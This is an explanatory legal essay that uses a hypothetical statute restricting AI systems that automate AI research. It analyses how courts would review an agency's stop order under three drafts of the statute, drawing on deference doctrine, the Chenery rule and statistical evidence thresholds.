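Suppose the Secretary who enforces the invented statute orders the developer of system X to stop building a successor. In the order, the Secretary finds that system X has crossed the threshold and gives the familiar figures: 80% of the code, 20% of research hours and at most 1.25 times the old pace. The developer sues. The result depends largely on which of three drafts Congress enacted:

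- Draft A restricts any system that "substantially automates AI research" and adds nothing else.
- Draft B uses the same phrase but lets the Secretary define it by rule, and makes the Secretary's findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.
- Draft C restricts any system that does at least 50% of a laboratory's research hours without human intervention, measured by a method the Secretary has published.

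| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary must find | How much work system X does, and that this is "substantial" | That system X meets the definition in the rule | That the share is at least 50% |
| Developer's best argument | "Substantially" means "in the main" | The definition does not fit the statutory phrase | 20% is less than 50% |
| What the court decides for itself | What the phrase means | How far the power to define extends | What counts as a research hour and as human intervention |
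| What it reviews with deference | The 20% estimate, and perhaps whether 20% is considerable | The line the Secretary chose, and the 20% estimate | The measurement |
| Likely result | Close, with the developer slightly ahead | The Secretary wins | The developer wins |

### Draft A: the bare phrase

Even if the developer accepts the 20% figure, the Secretary has to win twice, first on the meaning of "substantially" and then on whether 20% is considerable. Someone who gave the Secretary a 45% chance on the meaning, and a 75% chance after that, would put the overall chance at about one in three:

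0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 0.34

Those odds are only an illustration. The second is higher because the court may defer at that step.

### Draft B: a power to define

Draft B requires the Secretary to issue the rule before the order. A Secretary who skipped the rule and put the definition in the order would probably lose before the court considered any percentages.

Suppose the Secretary did issue a rule, after public comment, covering any system that takes over "at least 15% of research hours, before subtracting time spent checking its work". The agency's 20% meets that definition and the developer's estimate of 12.5% does not, so the experts' disagreement could decide the case. Without the words about checking, the developer could subtract the 50 hours of checking, which would lower the agency's figure to exactly 15%, and then look for one more small correction to bring it below the threshold.

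The developer would do better to challenge the rule. It could argue that no ordinary speaker calls 15% "substantial", so the Secretary has replaced the statutory phrase instead of defining it. But most judges would probably accept 15% if the Secretary explained it well. The developer could also argue that the Secretary gave no good reason for choosing 15% over 25%.

Once the rule contains a number, the clause on conclusive findings protects little besides the measurement. The clause would matter more if the rule covered systems that take over "a considerable share" of research hours, because someone would then have to judge whether 20% is considerable. The Secretary would then cite *Urias-Orellana*. The 1992 asylum decision behind that case applied an older clause, which made findings conclusive if "supported by reasonable, substantial, and probative evidence", and Draft B uses similar wording.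 But the U.S. Supreme Court has not relied on this history outside immigration cases.

### Draft C: a number in the statute

At 20%, the Secretary loses under Draft C. No reasonable person could find that 20% is at least 50%, and the 80% figure does not help because Congress chose to measure hours rather than code. A better explanation could not make the order valid, so the Secretary would need new evidence.

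A number does not remove every legal question, as the D.C. Circuit's *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) illustrates. A 1978 law gives special benefits to small power plants, including a guaranteed market, if their "power production capacity" is no more than 80 megawatts. The Broadview solar plant in Montana has three main parts:

- panels that generate up to 160 megawatts
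- a battery that stores up to 50 megawatts for later use
- inverters that convert up to 80 megawatts at a time into the alternating current the grid needs

The energy commission first counted the panels and rejected the plant. On rehearing it counted what the plant could send to the grid, and accepted it. The court upheld that second answer under *Chevron* in 2023. After *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told the judges to reconsider, and this time they interpreted the statutory phrase without deferring to the commission. They agreed about what the equipment could do but split over what the statute counts. Two of the three again counted the 80 megawatts the plant can send to the grid. Judge Walker, in dissent, counted 130, because the plant can put another 50 into the battery at the same time.

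Draft C similarly leaves room for dispute over whether a person who spends one minute approving an hour of system X's work counts as "human intervention". If any review counts, system X's share could be close to zero at a laboratory where people check all its code, but if only redoing the work counts, the share is 20%. The energy commission made a comparable choice in 1981 when it decided to subtract the electricity that a plant's own equipment consumes. It then focused on net output for decades, and the D.C. Circuit treated that consistency as support for the commission's reading. A Secretary would want to decide just as early how to treat checking time.

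The published method is the obvious place to define "human intervention", but the Secretary's power under Draft C to publish a way of measuring does not clearly include the power to define that term. Congress could avoid that argument by adding "as the method defines that term".

### An estimate of 52%

Now suppose that system X improves, and a new study under Draft C puts its share at 52%, with a range of 44% to 60%. If the range is a 95% confidence interval from a random sample of research hours, the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points:

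8 / 1.96 ≈ 4.1

The 50% line is 2 points below the estimate, or about half a standard error. If sampling error follows a bell curve and nobody has other information, there is about a 69% chance that the true share is above 50%.

One Secretary could find that system X has crossed the threshold because the best estimate is above it, while another could find that it has not because the estimate may be too high. For example, staff may forget to log brief corrections, and an expert might testify that allowing for this lowers the estimate by three points, to 49%. The range does not account for such mistakes because it covers only chance variation in the sample.

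A court could uphold either finding, because a reasonable person could believe either expert. But if the estimate were 40% with the same margin, the chance that the true share was above 50% would be under 1%, and the Secretary would need strong evidence from outside the study.

The Secretary's reason for the finding can still raise a legal dispute. Suppose the Secretary finds that system X has crossed the line because its share might be as high as 60% and the statute favors caution. The developer can then ask where the statute allows that reasoning, as the lobster fishers did. The Secretary would make the opposite mistake by refusing to act until the whole range is above 50%, because that demands near certainty, which Draft C does not mention. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that in formal hearings under the APA, an agency need only find that something is more likely than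 not, unless Congress provides otherwise. A 69% chance would meet that standard. Congress could prevent the dispute by providing that the central estimate controls.

### The Chenery rule

An order under Draft A that relied only on system X's share of the code would fail if the court decided that research hours were the correct measure, because judges will not uphold an order for a reason the agency never gave.

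The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The final plan would have converted preferred shares into stock in the new company. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it refused to let them convert those shares and allowed them only what they had paid, plus 4% interest.

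The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The justices found no such ban in those principles. In court, the Commission argued instead that its experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have had the power to make such a rule, but it had not used that power. He wrote that an order "may not stand if the agency has misconceived the law", and the Court sent the case back by four votes to three.

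Appeals courts treat trial judges differently from agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, the appeals court affirms, because sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal legislation for reasons Congress never gave. Frankfurter compared an agency to a jury. If a result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, judges cannot find it themselves. Likewise, if Congress assigned a judgment to an agency, neither judges nor the government's lawyers can make it for the agency.

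After the managers won, the Commission reconsidered their shares, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1947. Justice Murphy, who had dissented the first time, wrote the opinion. The complaint in the first dissent, that the Court was only making the Commission use more words, proved roughly correct for the managers.

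Whether an AI developer could keep building during a second round depends on whether the court cancels the order or only returns it to the Secretary. In the lobster case, the U.S. Court of Appeals (2023) canceled the agency's scientific opinion as it applied to the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries, but only sent the fishing rule back for more work. A developer should therefore ask the court to cancel the order.

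In *Morgan Stanley v. Public Utility District No. 1* (2008), the Supreme Court said that an agency's wrong rationale does not matter under the *Chenery* rule if the law required the same result anyway. Suppose that under Draft C everyone agreed that system X did 70% of research hours without human intervention, but the Secretary had cited only its share of the code. A court could probably uphold that order. It could not do the same if the figure were 20% under Draft A, because deciding whether 20% is considerable takes judgment.

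A less obvious risk under Draft B is that the Secretary explains in the rule that Congress itself meant 15%. In *Peter Pan Bus Lines v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to defer to an agency that wrongly thought Congress had dictated its reading. The Secretary should present the 15% as a choice and give reasons for it.

### How to write the order

The Secretary can protect a Draft A order by keeping its parts separate. In outline, it might contain four findings:

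1. "Substantially" means "to a considerable degree", and the statute measures research hours. The Secretary gives reasons from the text.
2. System X writes 80% of the code. It has taken over 20% of research hours, or 15% after subtracting time spent checking its work. It makes research at most 1.25 times as fast.
3. A share of 20% is considerable at this laboratory, given what the work involved and how long the share has lasted.
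4. The Secretary would reach the same conclusion from the 15% figure alone or, if the statute measures code, from the 80% figure alone. The Secretary gives reasons for each.

If the court rejects the first finding, the second is still usable, and the fourth may then save the order without further proceedings. In *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit said that it upholds a decision with several grounds if any one of them is valid, unless the agency would not have acted on that ground alone. The Secretary should therefore state that each ground is sufficient, if that is true.

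Alternative grounds cannot support the order under every reading of the statute. If "substantially" means "in the main" and the statutory measure is hours or speed, the Secretary cannot honestly make any finding about system X that supports the order. Claiming otherwise would make the rest of the order less credible.

In the first finding, the agency should also explain why its reading of the statute is the best one. The energy commission called its statute ambiguous, but on rehearing it also argued that its reading was the best, so it still had an argument for that reading after *Chevron* was overruled.

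One way to test a draft order is to give the second finding to someone who rejects the first. If that person can still work out whether system X crosses the line as they would draw it, the facts are separate from the definition. Another test is to ask what would have to change for the Secretary to lift the order. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives requires every emergency order to include criteria for lifting it. To write those criteria, a Secretary who had called 20% "considerable" without naming a line would have to come close to naming one.

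### Signs of a mislabeled question

The table lists signs that one side has described a question as the wrong kind.

| What a reader may find | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|
| A technical annex to the order counts an hour as automated whenever AI wrote the first draft | The meaning of "automates", which is law |
| The Secretary calls the finding specific to one laboratory, but the reasons fit any laboratory with a coding assistant | A general rule, which is law |
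| An analyst uses the highest estimate "because the statute is protective" | What the statute allows, which is law |
| The developer argues that "AI research" cannot include work measured from time logs | The quality of the test, which is fact |
| The developer accepts the 20% figure, then argues that the logs exaggerate it | The measurement, which is fact |
| The developer calls it "legal error" to believe the agency's expert | The weight of the evidence, which is fact |

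Definitions in a technical annex are easy to miss because they look like instructions to the staff. A reader can find them by searching for phrases such as "for purposes of this analysis" or "we count". If changing a sentence would change the result while every measurement stayed the same, that sentence is a definition and belongs in the order itself.

What the developer wants the Secretary to do next helps show whether its brief disputes the meaning of the statute or the test. A developer with a real argument about a word will propose another meaning and explain how it changes the result. If the developer asks for a larger sample or a different expert, the dispute is about the test, even if the brief begins with a dictionary definition.

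In the case about Munro's sculpture, the two sides disagreed over whether the Copyright Office had interpreted the law or applied it to facts. In the briefs that Stephenson quotes, Munro's lawyers complained that the trial court had deferred to the Office's "(mis)interpretations" of "originality". The Office replied that it had only applied a settled legal standard to facts, and the appeals court agreed.

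Some objections can be read as either factual or legal. When the developer of system X objects that the system writes only easy code, the developer may mean that people used to write that code quickly, which lowers the share of hours from 20% to 12.5%. That is a factual claim, and the court would probably defer to the Secretary on it. The developer may also mean that easy code is not research at all, which lowers the share to zero and is a claim about what the statute means. The developer can make both arguments but should put them under separate headings, because the court will review them differently.
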